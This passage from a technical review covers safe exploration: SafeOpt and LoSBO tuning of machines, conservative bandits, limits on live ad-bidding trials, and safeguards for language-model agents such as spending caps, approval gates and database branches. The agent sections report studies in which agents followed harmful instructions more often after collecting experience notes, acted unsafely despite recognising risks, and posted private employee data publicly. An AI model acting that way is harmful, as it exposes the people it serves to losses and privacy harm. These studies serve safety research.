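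Both arguments can be right, since a blocker is also a model of danger, which a person supplies through examples. The better choice depends on whether a particular danger is easier to define or to recognize. In Pong, a one-line rule about the height of the paddle would have replaced more than four hours of labelling. In Road Runner, a shield would need a model of how the Coyote moves, while a person can see that the agent is about to die. But a correct rule also works in places that nobody thought to label, so a shield with an accurate model of the Coyote would have worked even in the corner where the Road Runner agent got past its first blocker.

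Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that existing shields need too much modelling or advance computation. They suggest that the designer list only some of the forbidden actions, using simple features of the situation. The agent learns the rest from experience, including actions that are safe but can never lead to the best result. This saves the designer work, but the agent has to try an unlisted dangerous action before it can learn to avoid it. Politowicz and colleagues say that their shields guarantee safety, which is true only if the list contains every unsafe action. The approach is reasonable for dangers that do little damage when the agent discovers them, as long as the designer lists the catastrophic ones.

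For the plug-inserting arms, an engineer could quickly write a rule such as "never exceed three newtons." Dividing each of the state's 21 numbers into just ten levels would give 10²¹ combinations, far too many to check, but a shield for the connector pins might need only the sideways force and a limit on how quickly it can rise when the plug touches the rim. To find out how quickly the force rises, the engineer would have to press real plugs against real sockets, and might bend some pins. Safe Bayesian optimization, which tests outward from settings already known to be safe, is one way to collect these measurements with less risk.

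## Testing outward from settings known to be safe

An engineer who wants to measure forces on the connector pins probably already knows one speed at which the arm inserts a plug without bending anything. *Safe Bayesian optimization* starts from a known safe setting like this. After each test, a program uses the results so far to work out which untried settings are safe, and the machine tries only those. This method checks a whole setting, such as a speed or a controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to an error), before each trial, whereas a shield checks each action while the machine runs.

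### Estimates with a margin of error

The program has to estimate what will happen at settings that nobody has tried. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, the statistical method that Cheng and colleagues used for the errors in their models. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar results. From a handful of measurements it computes two numbers for every possible setting a. One is a best estimate, μ(a). The other is an uncertainty, σ(a), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The program then assumes that the true result lies between the *confidence bounds*

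μ(a) − β × σ(a) and μ(a) + β × σ(a),

where a larger β makes it more cautious.

The engineer has to decide in advance what counts as similar by choosing a formula called a *kernel* and a distance called the *length scale*. With one common kernel, the results at two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.48, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales. If the length scale is too long, the program underestimates the uncertainty at settings far from any measurement.

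### One round of SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Every setting it tests has to score above a safety threshold. In a medical treatment, for example, the score might be the patient's comfort. Sui and colleagues tried it on synthetic data, film recommendations and spinal cord stimulation. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to machines that have to respect several safety limits unrelated to their performance score. Each round has four steps:

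1. The program computes the safe set, meaning all the settings that it can currently certify.
2. Within that set, it picks out the settings that might turn out to be the best, and those whose results might certify new settings.
3. The machine tests whichever of these has the widest range between its confidence bounds.
4. The program adds the result to the Gaussian process and starts again.

In an example with invented numbers, the connector pins can take 3 newtons of sideways force, and the safety margin is 3 minus the highest force during an insertion. The margin changes by at most 0.25 newtons for each mm/s of speed. A faster arm may finish sooner, but it may also jam and have to start again, so each attempt gets a score for quickness. The program considers speeds from 6 mm/s upwards in steps of 2. After tests at 6, 8 and 10 mm/s, it has these ranges:

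| Speed (mm/s) | Safety margin (newtons) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 to 2.3 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 5.6 to 6.0 |
| 12 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 5.4 to 7.0 |
| 14 | 0.1 to 1.3 | 5.0 to 7.8 |

The margin at 10 mm/s is at least 1.0, so the arm can safely go up to 1.0 / 0.25 = 4 mm/s faster. That certifies 12 and 14 mm/s but not 16.

The highest score the program can count on is 5.6, at 10 mm/s. The scores at 6 and 8 mm/s can't reach that, so only 10, 12 and 14 could be the best speed. The program then uses the upper bounds on the margin to find tests that might enlarge the safe set. If the margin at 14 mm/s turned out to be its upper bound of 1.3, the margin at 16 would be at least 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the program could certify 16 as safe. A margin at the upper bound for 12 mm/s would also certify 16 (1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4), but one at the upper bound for 10 would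 not (1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1). The ranges at 14 mm/s are the widest in both columns, so the arm tests that speed.

Suppose the force peaks at 2.6 newtons and the range for the margin narrows to 0.2 to 0.6. The lower bound now certifies only another 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 mm/s, which isn't enough to reach 16 mm/s. The arm would probably try 12 mm/s next, the only certified speed it hasn't tested.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, there is a high probability (say 99%) that no test in the whole run breaks a limit. After enough tests, the program also finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. In their experiments, they simplified the method by certifying any setting whose margin had a lower bound above zero, without using a limit on how fast the margin changes, and by fixing the multiplier β at 2.

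With a fixed multiplier, the program roughly controls the risk of each test instead of the risk of the whole run. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a setting on the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent tests on the edge would have a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. Most tests are further inside the safe set, so the real risk should be lower.

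### Thirty flights and a crash

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. In the first experiment the program tuned two controller gains, and each test was a five-second flight. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the starting one. The experimenters deliberately let the program search a range that included gains certain to crash the drone. In 30 tests it never chose an unsafe setting, and the tuned controller was much faster and smoother than the original.

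Thirty tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If each test had a 5% chance of being unsafe, about one in five runs of thirty tests would still have no violations.

The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller and scored it by how closely the drone followed its target position. When the only safety rule was a minimum score, the program moved towards very aggressive settings, which scored well but amplified the noise in the drone's measurements. The experimenters stopped after a serious crash. They then added a second rule limiting the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. With this rule, the program stopped expanding its search before it broke either limit.

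The method can therefore protect the machine only from dangers for which the engineer has set a measurable limit. Here, the engineers knew that fast rotation often means a drone is unstable, and the program could not work that out from the score.

In the last experiments, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one metre. The program first tuned the controller at 1 m/s, then used those results to choose safe settings for higher speeds, up to 1.8 m/s. Above that speed, the drone could not stay close enough to the circle. Such transfer needs at least one certified setting for each new condition. Without one, the program can stop and request help from an expert.

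### Five violations or none

In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) tested SafeOpt in a simulation of a motor drive that positions the wheel of an industrial grinding machine. The program tuned two gains, starting with 15 measurements and then running 50 tests. A violation meant that the simulated drive overshot its target by more than a set limit, so none of the violations damaged a real machine.

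| Method | Median violations in 50 tests | Final cost (× 10⁻⁴, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, tuned | 5 | 1.55 |
| SafeOpt, fixed | 0 | 1.59 |
| Khosravi and colleagues' own method | 1 | 1.50 |

(The cost measures errors in the drive's position, not money.)

In the tuned version, the program chose the length scales and other details of the Gaussian process to fit the first 15 measurements. In the fixed version, the experimenters chose more cautious values for the safety limit, including shorter length scales. These values seem to have prevented most of the violations, but also to have slowed progress and made the final cost nearly 3% higher.

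These figures are medians, so the zero means only that at least half of the runs had no violations. Khosravi and colleagues don't say how many runs they did. They used a version of SafeOpt that searches with a swarm of candidate settings and has only heuristic safety guarantees, so the five violations don't contradict the original theorem.

Their own method multiplies the improvement it expects from each setting by the chance that the setting respects the limit, which discourages risky settings without excluding them. It still caused fewer violations than tuned SafeOpt because the best gains were far from the limit. SafeOpt kept testing near the limit to enlarge its safe set, although this machine had no useful settings there.

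For the real grinding machine, Khosravi and colleagues added precautions to their own method. They first raised each gain until the drive began to vibrate too much, which took 26 experiments, and then searched only up to 75% of those values. The whole process took 46 experiments and halved the overshoot, but they don't report how many violations occurred. An earlier search on the real machine had chosen gains right at the limit of the safe range. Those gains were acceptable during tuning, which was done without grinding, but the extra forces of grinding could have made them unsafe, so the team added a penalty for settings close to the limit.

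### The bound that users don't know

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on choosing β correctly. The theory sets it to

β = B + a term for measurement noise,

where the second term also depends on how much the data can reveal and how certain the user wants to be. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, a number that measures how large and how jagged the function is according to the chosen kernel.

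Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that users have no way of knowing B. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has derived a limit on it from the kind of knowledge engineers have. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the correct β with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee. Engineers can't adjust the guess by trial and error, because the first error might break the machine.

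To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. A test counted as a violation if its true value was below the safety threshold.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
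| The same, on the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 89% | 89% | 82% | 77% | 91% |

(Final performance is how far the chosen setting gets from the safety threshold to the best possible value.)

Guessing β = 2 led to violations in about one run in 25 on average across the 100 functions, but in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst one. An engineer with a new machine doesn't know which kind of function it has.

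With the correct limit B, there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never got started because the confidence bounds were too wide for the program to certify any new settings as safe. Overestimating B to be safe made this much worse. Even with a correct B, violations occurred again when the experimenters gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long.

Researchers are still working on this problem. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to estimate the norm from data. Its example uses 50 measurements, which someone would first have to collect safely on a dangerous machine. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of noise but still assumes that the user knows the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) measures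 uncertainty differently and proves, under its own assumptions, that each test is safe with high probability.

### Relying on a maximum slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). It relies on two limits that an engineer can more easily understand. The first, L, is the most that the result can change for each unit of change in the setting, like the 0.25 newtons per mm/s in the plug example. The second, E, is the largest possible measurement error. After measuring a result y at setting a, LoSBO certifies every setting a′ for which

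y − E − L × |a − a′| ≥ the safety threshold.

The proof is that the true result is at least y − E at a and falls by at most L times the distance on the way to a′. If both limits are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

In the plug example, the arm measured a margin of 0.4 newtons at 14 mm/s. If the measurement error is at most 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.3, so LoSBO certifies speeds up to 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 mm/s faster.

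LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to test next. A poor choice of β or length scale can waste tests but can't make them unsafe, so the engineer can adjust these values during the run.

One drawback is that the engineer must know L before the first test. Estimating it from data would require tests, which would themselves have to be safe. In the simulations, the experimenters calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. The absence of violations with LoSBO therefore confirms the proof but doesn't show how well people choose L in practice.

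Progress is also very slow when the danger can rise sharply with a small change in the setting. If the force on the pins could rise by 2.5 newtons per mm/s instead of 0.25, the same measurement would justify raising the speed by only another 0.12 mm/s.

LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw this in their experiments. This seems a good trade for dangerous machines, since a poor final setting costs much less than a broken machine. An engineer who has no idea of the maximum slope shouldn't use either method without some other protection.

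### What has worked on hardware

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on physical machines. Sixteen of them used safe exploration, on machines that included quadrotors, a legged robot, a racing car, a free-electron laser and precision drives for the semiconductor industry, so the method works outside simulations. Menn, one of LoSBO's developers, and colleagues have also used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller.

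Most of the safe-exploration studies still use a fixed guess for β. Stenger and colleagues accept that this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, but think the guess can still make a program usefully cautious. The racing-car study reported violations caused by wrong settings in the Gaussian process, the same weakness that Fiedler and colleagues found in simulation. Stenger and colleagues also say that an upper limit on the slope is not easy to find, and suggest using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Using a simulation would bring back the simulator's errors, but only in one number, which the engineer can increase to be safe.

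The review classifies the studies by machine and method, so it can't show how often safe exploration fails or how much damage it prevents. Published studies probably also make safe exploration look more successful than it is, because a team whose machine broke halfway through may have had nothing to publish.

More than half of the 110 studies used ordinary Bayesian optimization with no special protection. This can be sensible when a crash only spoils one trial because, as Fiedler and colleagues note, a method that tolerates a few crashes can then try riskier settings and find a better policy. Other methods, such as conservative bandits, explore carefully from a default option without trying to rule out every bad result.

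### Safe settings that the search never reaches

A program that moves outward in small certified steps can't cross a dangerous gap. Suppose a motor runs smoothly below 40 turns per second and above 60, but shakes itself apart in between. If the engineer starts SafeOpt at 20, it will approach 40 and stop. It won't find the settings above 60, even if they are much better, because no measurement it can safely take would show that they are safe.

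*GoSafe* (2021) gets around this by watching the machine during each trial. It first learns which situations a backup controller can still rescue the machine from. It can then try a setting on the far side of a gap and switch to the backup if the machine gets into trouble. *GoSafe* proves that this method finds the best safe setting overall under certain conditions, and reports tests on hardware. The method works only if trouble develops slowly enough for the backup to act. It could help with a pendulum that begins to swing too far, but probably not with a pin that bends on first contact.

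### Too many settings

SafeOpt checks every combination of settings on a grid. With 20 values for each setting, there are 400 combinations for two settings, 8,000 for three and 64 million for six. Fiedler and colleagues describe such algorithms as impractical for more than three settings.

LoSBO also has a version that needs no grid. Each test certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, and an ordinary search routine can look for the next test inside these balls. This makes the computation manageable, but each test still certifies only a very small share of the possible combinations. If a test certifies a tenth of the range of every setting, it covers 10% of the combinations with one setting, 1% with two and a millionth with six.

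Most of the hardware studies in Stenger and colleagues' review tuned fewer than ten settings. In Voigt and Haddadin's study, the program that inserted plugs without unusual damage had 33, and a neural network can have millions. Safe Bayesian optimization is therefore best suited to controllers that people have already designed, with only a few numbers left to adjust. An engineer with 33 settings could keep 30 at values that already work and test outward on the other three, but would probably miss better combinations that involve changing the 30 fixed settings.

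## Learning with real money and live data

A program that learns to set prices or buy advertising loses money directly, so its owner can read the loss from the accounts, whereas someone has to work out the cost when a learning robot breaks a motor. The program's owner usually also has an existing policy that earns a known amount, and can compare each experiment with what that policy would have earned.

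### A reserve for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned this comparison into a safeguard. They describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a small sum for every click on its website. Its manager suspects a different page would earn more, but the company needs cash and can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue.

In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses one of several options in each round and sees only what that option earned. A *conservative bandit* algorithm lets the agent try new options only if, after every round,

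total earnings so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the existing option would have earned so far.

For Zonlex, α is 0.1, so the agent's total earnings must never fall below 90% of what the existing page would have earned. It can spend anything above that minimum on experiments.

Suppose the existing page earns $100 a day and a new page might earn nothing. Each day with the existing page adds $10 to the reserve, and a day without income would use up $90, so the agent has to wait nine days before its first experiment.

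| Day | Page | Earned that day | Total | Required minimum | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Existing (since day 1) | $100 | $900 | $810 | $90 |
| 10 | New page A | $60 | $960 | $900 | $60 |
| 11 | Existing | $100 | $1,060 | $990 | $70 |
| 12 | Existing | $100 | $1,160 | $1,080 | $80 |
| 13 | Existing | $100 | $1,260 | $1,170 | $90 |
| 14 | New page B | $130 | $1,390 | $1,260 | $130 |

The agent can't experiment on day 11, because a day without income would leave the total at $960, below the required $990. Page B earns more than the existing page, so the agent can afford another experiment on day 15. If Zonlex could accept only a 1% loss, the agent would have to wait 99 days before its first experiment.

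This bookkeeping works because money is interchangeable, so a good week can make up for a bad day. Physical damage can't be offset this way, because a bent pin stays bent however many later insertions succeed.

With the ledger, the agent assumes the worst about every experiment, which makes sense when earnings follow no fixed pattern. If each option has a stable average, the agent can be less cautious. Wu and colleagues' main algorithm uses confidence bounds, as SafeOpt does. It picks the option with the highest upper bound, then checks whether the reserve would stay above zero even if every new option were only as good as its lower bound. If not, it uses the existing option. As results come in, the lower bounds of good options rise and the agent can try them more often.

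With high probability, this algorithm meets the condition after every round. The caution adds regret roughly in proportion to

number of new options / (α × average earnings of the existing option),

so halving the permitted loss doubles the addition. It barely grows with time, and therefore matters less the longer the agent runs. An agent that first builds up its whole reserve and only then starts to experiment does much worse, because its caution multiplies the regret. Wu and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of about this size. They tested theirs only in simulation, where it eventually did nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

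### What the ledger leaves out

The reserve can grow dangerously large. After a year with the existing page, Zonlex's agent would have a reserve of $3,650, enough for 40 straight days without income. A company that needs cash every week might not survive that. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition. The agent's expected earnings must reach the set share in every round, so it can't save up for a risky experiment.

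Bad luck can also push actual earnings below the minimum, even when expected earnings are guaranteed to stay above it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the minimum to the rewards the agent actually receives.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, returning to the existing policy may not rebuild the reserve straight away. For example, a shop that has driven customers away with high prices will earn less than before when it restores its old prices.

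The ledger's most serious gap for a business is that it treats zero as the worst possible result, when an advertising campaign can cost more than it brings in. If an experiment could lose $500 in a day, the agent would need a reserve of $590, or 59 days of waiting. If nobody knows the largest possible loss, no reserve is guaranteed to be large enough.

### Bidding for advertisements on Taobao

Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the shopping site Taobao, has tested this kind of limit with real advertisers. An advertiser sets a budget, and a program bids for each chance to show an advertisement. The program's state is the time left, the money left and the money spent. Its action is its bid level, and its reward is the total value of the advertising slots it wins.

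Developers used to train such programs only in simulators built from past auctions. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, found that the simulator predicted live performance poorly. Of the ten policies they ranked, the simulator's top policy came ninth in live tests, and the live winner had ranked seventh in the simulator. They therefore let the agent learn from live auctions instead.

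Their safeguard limits how far an exploratory bid can stray from the existing policy's bid. Apart from a factor for delayed rewards, the largest permitted difference is

permitted loss / (L × n),

where n is the number of steps on which the agent explores in a day, and L is the most that the day's total value can change when the bid changes by one unit. Suppose the existing policy wins 1,000 points of value a day and the advertiser can accept a loss of 50. If a 1% change in the bid costs at most 2 points and the agent explores on five steps, its bids can differ by up to 50 / (2 × 5) = 5%. As with LoSBO, the guarantee depends on knowing a maximum slope.

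Mou and colleagues set the permitted loss at 5% and compared two ways of exploring with the existing policy on 1,300 advertisers. With purely random variation around the existing bids, the advertisers won 3.32% less value and spent 1.11% more. When the program shifted the variation towards bids that the learning agent predicted would work well, they won 1.83% less value and spent 0.67% more, so they paid about 2.5% more for each unit of value.

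Both losses were below 5%, which supports the method. But these are averages, and some advertisers may have lost much more. The team didn't try unlimited exploration on live advertisers, so the test can't show how much money the limit saved.

Four successive policies that the agent learned won 3.20%, 3.41%, 3.57% and 3.75% more value than an earlier method that trains in a simulator. The agent learned the first policy from records of the existing one, before it had explored, so exploration seems to have added only about 0.55 percentage points. At that rate, it takes a little over three days of better bidding to make up for the value lost in a day of exploring with one advertiser's money (1.83 / 0.55 = 3.3).

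That would be quick on a platform with many thousands of advertisers, but the differences are small, and a second comparison in the same study shows a different pattern of gains. The advertisers in the exploring group bore the loss from the experiments, but they may not be the ones who benefit, since the improved policy could serve everyone.

### Later live trials

A fixed limit on bids also rules out good bids. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, add that the right size for the limit is very hard to determine. Their program, also tested at Alibaba, allows an exploratory bid of any size if

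value won so far today + predicted value for the rest of the day ≥ (1 − ε) × the safe policy's usual total.

The prediction assumes that the agent makes this one exploratory bid and then follows a safe policy. If the safe policy usually wins 100 points a day and ε is 0.1, the day's total must be at least 90. An agent that has won 45 points by noon can make the bid if it is predicted to win another 47 that day, but not if it is predicted to win only 43. This condition resembles the bandit ledger, but it counts future earnings as well as past ones, so the agent can explore in the morning, before it has built up a reserve. The proof that the expected total stays above the limit relies on accurate predictions, which the program has to estimate from data.

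In a simulation with ε at 0.3, exploration reduced the value by 13.7%, well inside the limit. With ε at 0.1, it caused no loss. When the permitted loss was 5%, the new policy improved after one round by 15.2% with no safeguard, 10.9% with this one and 3.3% with a fixed limit on bids. This safeguard therefore reduced the improvement by about a quarter, while the cruder limit on bids eliminated most of it.

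In the live trial, the agent collected data from 20,000 advertising campaigns in each of four rounds. The final policy gained 3.59% more value than a fixed policy trained on old records. Li and colleagues report the cost of exploring only for the simulation, so its cost in the live trial is unknown.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, restricts live learning even more tightly. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HOBA*, warn that an agent experimenting freely with bids can use up an advertiser's budget within minutes. Their agent therefore only chooses, every two minutes, from a small set of bidding programs that the developers have already trained and checked. A language model adjusts the limits on bids and spending once an hour, and ordinary code cuts any setting that falls outside a fixed range. If the model's output is still invalid after three retries, the system keeps the previous settings.

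The live system raised "target cost", the study's main measure of business value, by 3.6%. Like Alibaba's final results, that figure describes how well the system works but doesn't measure the losses its limits prevented.

Pricing trials have used past sales as a further check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment on Tmall, another Alibaba site, that began in July 2018 and set the real prices of thousands of products. Before a policy set any prices, the developers scored it on old sales, counting only those made at close to the price the policy would have charged. This check removes policies that would have done badly at familiar prices, but it can't evaluate prices that nobody has ever charged, which is where an experiment is most likely to go wrong.

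*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that many industrial bidding systems learn only from recorded data, for safety and stability. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) calls live trial and error unfeasible in advertising. The Alibaba trials suggest that it is feasible, at least for a company that can spread small, limited experiments over thousands of advertisers. A single business with one budget has much less room for error.

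### Software agents that learn from experience

A bidding program can do little except bid, but an agent built on a language model may have access to files, email and a payment account, so it can lose money in many more ways.

Some of these agents learn without changing the language model. After each task, the agent writes a note about what worked, and before a new task it looks up the most relevant notes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes agents more dangerous. They let agents based on seven language models collect notes from harmless tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions.

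The share rose for all seven models on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, for example, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agents did not simply lose track of their instructions in a longer text, since GPT-4o's share was 38% when the experimenters replaced the notes with other text of the same length. Looking up more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

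Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the notes, which record how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. Recordings of careful human pilots have a similar gap. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks.

The study measured obedience to harmful instructions, not accidents or lost money. Still, it gives an owner reason to doubt that a month of harmless practice makes an agent safe to trust with a larger budget.

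Human guidance can help such agents much more than their own notes do. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated office with tasks such as checking transactions and planning advertising campaigns. On a set of hard tasks, hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. In a separate two-day test, feedback from the first day lowered the agent's overall score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36.

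These scores measure the share of checkpoints the agent passed, so they don't show whether guidance reduced losses. An agent could pass 83% of its checkpoints and still lose more money than an agent that did nothing, if one mistake sent a large payment to the wrong account.

### Spending caps

A spending cap works best when the bank or payment system enforces it and the agent cannot raise it. For example, an agent that can spend only from a prepaid card with $200 on it can lose at most $200.

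An agent with a cap on its total spending can still waste the whole budget at once, so the owner can release the money gradually. If a bidding agent receives a daily budget of $1,000 in 48 equal parts, one every half hour, a fault that someone notices within the first half hour costs at most $21, instead of up to $1,000.

Spending caps also don't measure what the agent earns. An agent that wastes $1,000 every day would stay within a daily cap of $1,000 and lose $30,000 in a month. A conservative condition would catch this, because it compares the agent's earnings with those of the existing policy. Using both protects the owner against sudden and slow losses. But neither covers a deleted customer file, or a contract the agent signs today that the owner has to pay for next year.

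### Approval before irreversible steps

The owner can require the agent to get a person's approval before taking actions of that kind. Most of an agent's steps, such as reading a page or drafting a reply, are easy to undo, so the person has far fewer decisions to make if only payments, deletions and outgoing messages need approval.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that the language models of the time were bad at deciding for themselves when to ask for guidance. They tested each model in three ways, using 328 simulated tool-use situations, some of which risked financial loss. The models recognized the danger more than 98% of the time when given a general description of a risky action, but only 78% of the time on average when shown a full record of an agent taking that action. When they had to act in the same situations themselves,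 they behaved completely safely in at most 26% of cases.

The team then added a checking step. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of the model summarizes the situation in general terms and another looks for risks. If the second copy finds any, the agent has to propose something else. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of safe behaviour from 9% to 72%, compared with 54% when the agent was simply told to be careful. Even with the check, more than a quarter of the cases fell short of full safety.

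These agents were not learning during the test, and newer models may do better. The results still support having the account or the operating system enforce a fixed list of actions that need approval, rather than relying on an agent's own judgement.

Even a good list can miss things. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one ordinary web request can start background jobs, call outside services, write files and change a database. A person who approves the request may not know what it will set off.

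### Working on a copy

An agent that works on a copy of the data can make mistakes without damaging the original. The copy is a *branch*, which looks like the full database but stores only the agent's changes. After the agent tries something in the branch and checks the result, the owner can keep the changes or discard the branch.

Branching a database lets an agent learn by trial and error from actions that would otherwise be irreversible, but it needs many branches. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on simulated tasks in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change it and evaluate the result. None completed the benchmark, even at a modest size. In one search that needed 1,000 steps, one system completed 3% of them because it limits how many branches can exist at once. Another completed 17% before reaching the two-hour limit. These systems work well for a few long-lived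 branches created by people, which may be enough for an agent that makes one careful attempt at a time.

The copy also has to include everything the agent's work depends on. If an agent changes a database through a running program, and the computer copies only the program, the changes go into the real database. If it copies only the database, the program may keep using outdated information. Ang and colleagues built a prototype that saves the state of the whole system. In early tests, the prototype saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.5 seconds, while an existing tool took 8.8 seconds.

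A copy cannot undo a bank transfer or an email. Outside services would have to offer test versions, or the owner would have to simulate those services, and the agent would then learn from a simulator with the usual errors.

A branch can also pass on mistakes when the owner merges it into the real data. Ang and colleagues suggest rules that the database enforces. In their example, a tax agent turns receipts into business expenses. One rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt, and another stops the agent from deducting more than half the cost of a meal. The database checks these rules as it runs each command, which adds almost no delay. When the team asked two leading language models whether commands broke a very simple rule, the models scored only 0.4 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms.

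The study measured speed and completed steps, but not how much damage branches or rules prevent. That amount will depend on how often agents make mistakes that nobody notices before the merge.

### Recovering after harm

When prevention fails, the agent may be able to repair some of the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* used human guidance to improve these repairs. The researchers described harms that a software agent might cause, including financial harm, and collected 1,130 judgments in which people compared two recovery plans. People generally preferred quick plans that dealt with the immediate problem to thorough ones that also guarded against future trouble.

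The team trained a small model to predict these preferences. When harm has occurred, the agent writes ten recovery plans, the model scores them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The team tested this on 50 tasks in a virtual computer, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of private employee data in a public chat channel. To limit the harm, it deleted the message, checked who still had access, sent the file to the right channel and told the people concerned.

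According to a statistical model of the human ratings, people would prefer the guided recovery to the ordinary agent's in 67% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much of a lost sum the agent would get back. People's agreement about which plans were best was also only slightly better than chance, so a plan that suits most people could be wrong for a particular business. Recovery also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a colleague having read the private spreadsheet.

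The agents in this study were not learning, although the same repairs could help agents that are. The method also assumes that something has already detected the harm. If an agent misreads one supplier's invoices and overpays a little each week, months could pass before anyone notices, and by then the supplier may have spent the money.

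## Results from factories, buildings, roads and homes

Laboratory experiments with learning machines usually last hours or days, with researchers nearby. Some companies have run learned controllers for months or years, through changing weather and with staff who also had other duties. These companies mostly publish figures on energy, product quality or distance driven, and rarely on damage.

### Google's data centres

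In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves, but they said this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the cooling directly.

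Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards any action whose predicted effect is too uncertain, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy within a list of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a second list. If the program breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

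Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Google had confined the program to a narrow range of settings, giving up some energy savings for safety. Gamble and Gao don't say how large the lost savings were, how often the program broke a limit, or how often operators stepped in. They measured the gain against the data centres' past performance, so other changes at the sites could account for part of it.

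*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because public sources don't rule out a simpler kind of predictive control. Either way, the program kept learning from new data while it ran the cooling.

### Two commercial buildings

There is much better evidence from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL). They used an algorithm similar to Google's at two sites: a university, and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Every five minutes, it worked as follows:

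1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 fixed limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply, over the next 15 minutes.
3. It removed every combination that might break one of those 24 limits, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
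4. It usually took the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it explored, choosing at random among combinations that looked promising, with a preference for uncertain ones.

At 288 decisions a day, 5% comes to about 14 experiments, and each one had to pass the same checks as any other action.

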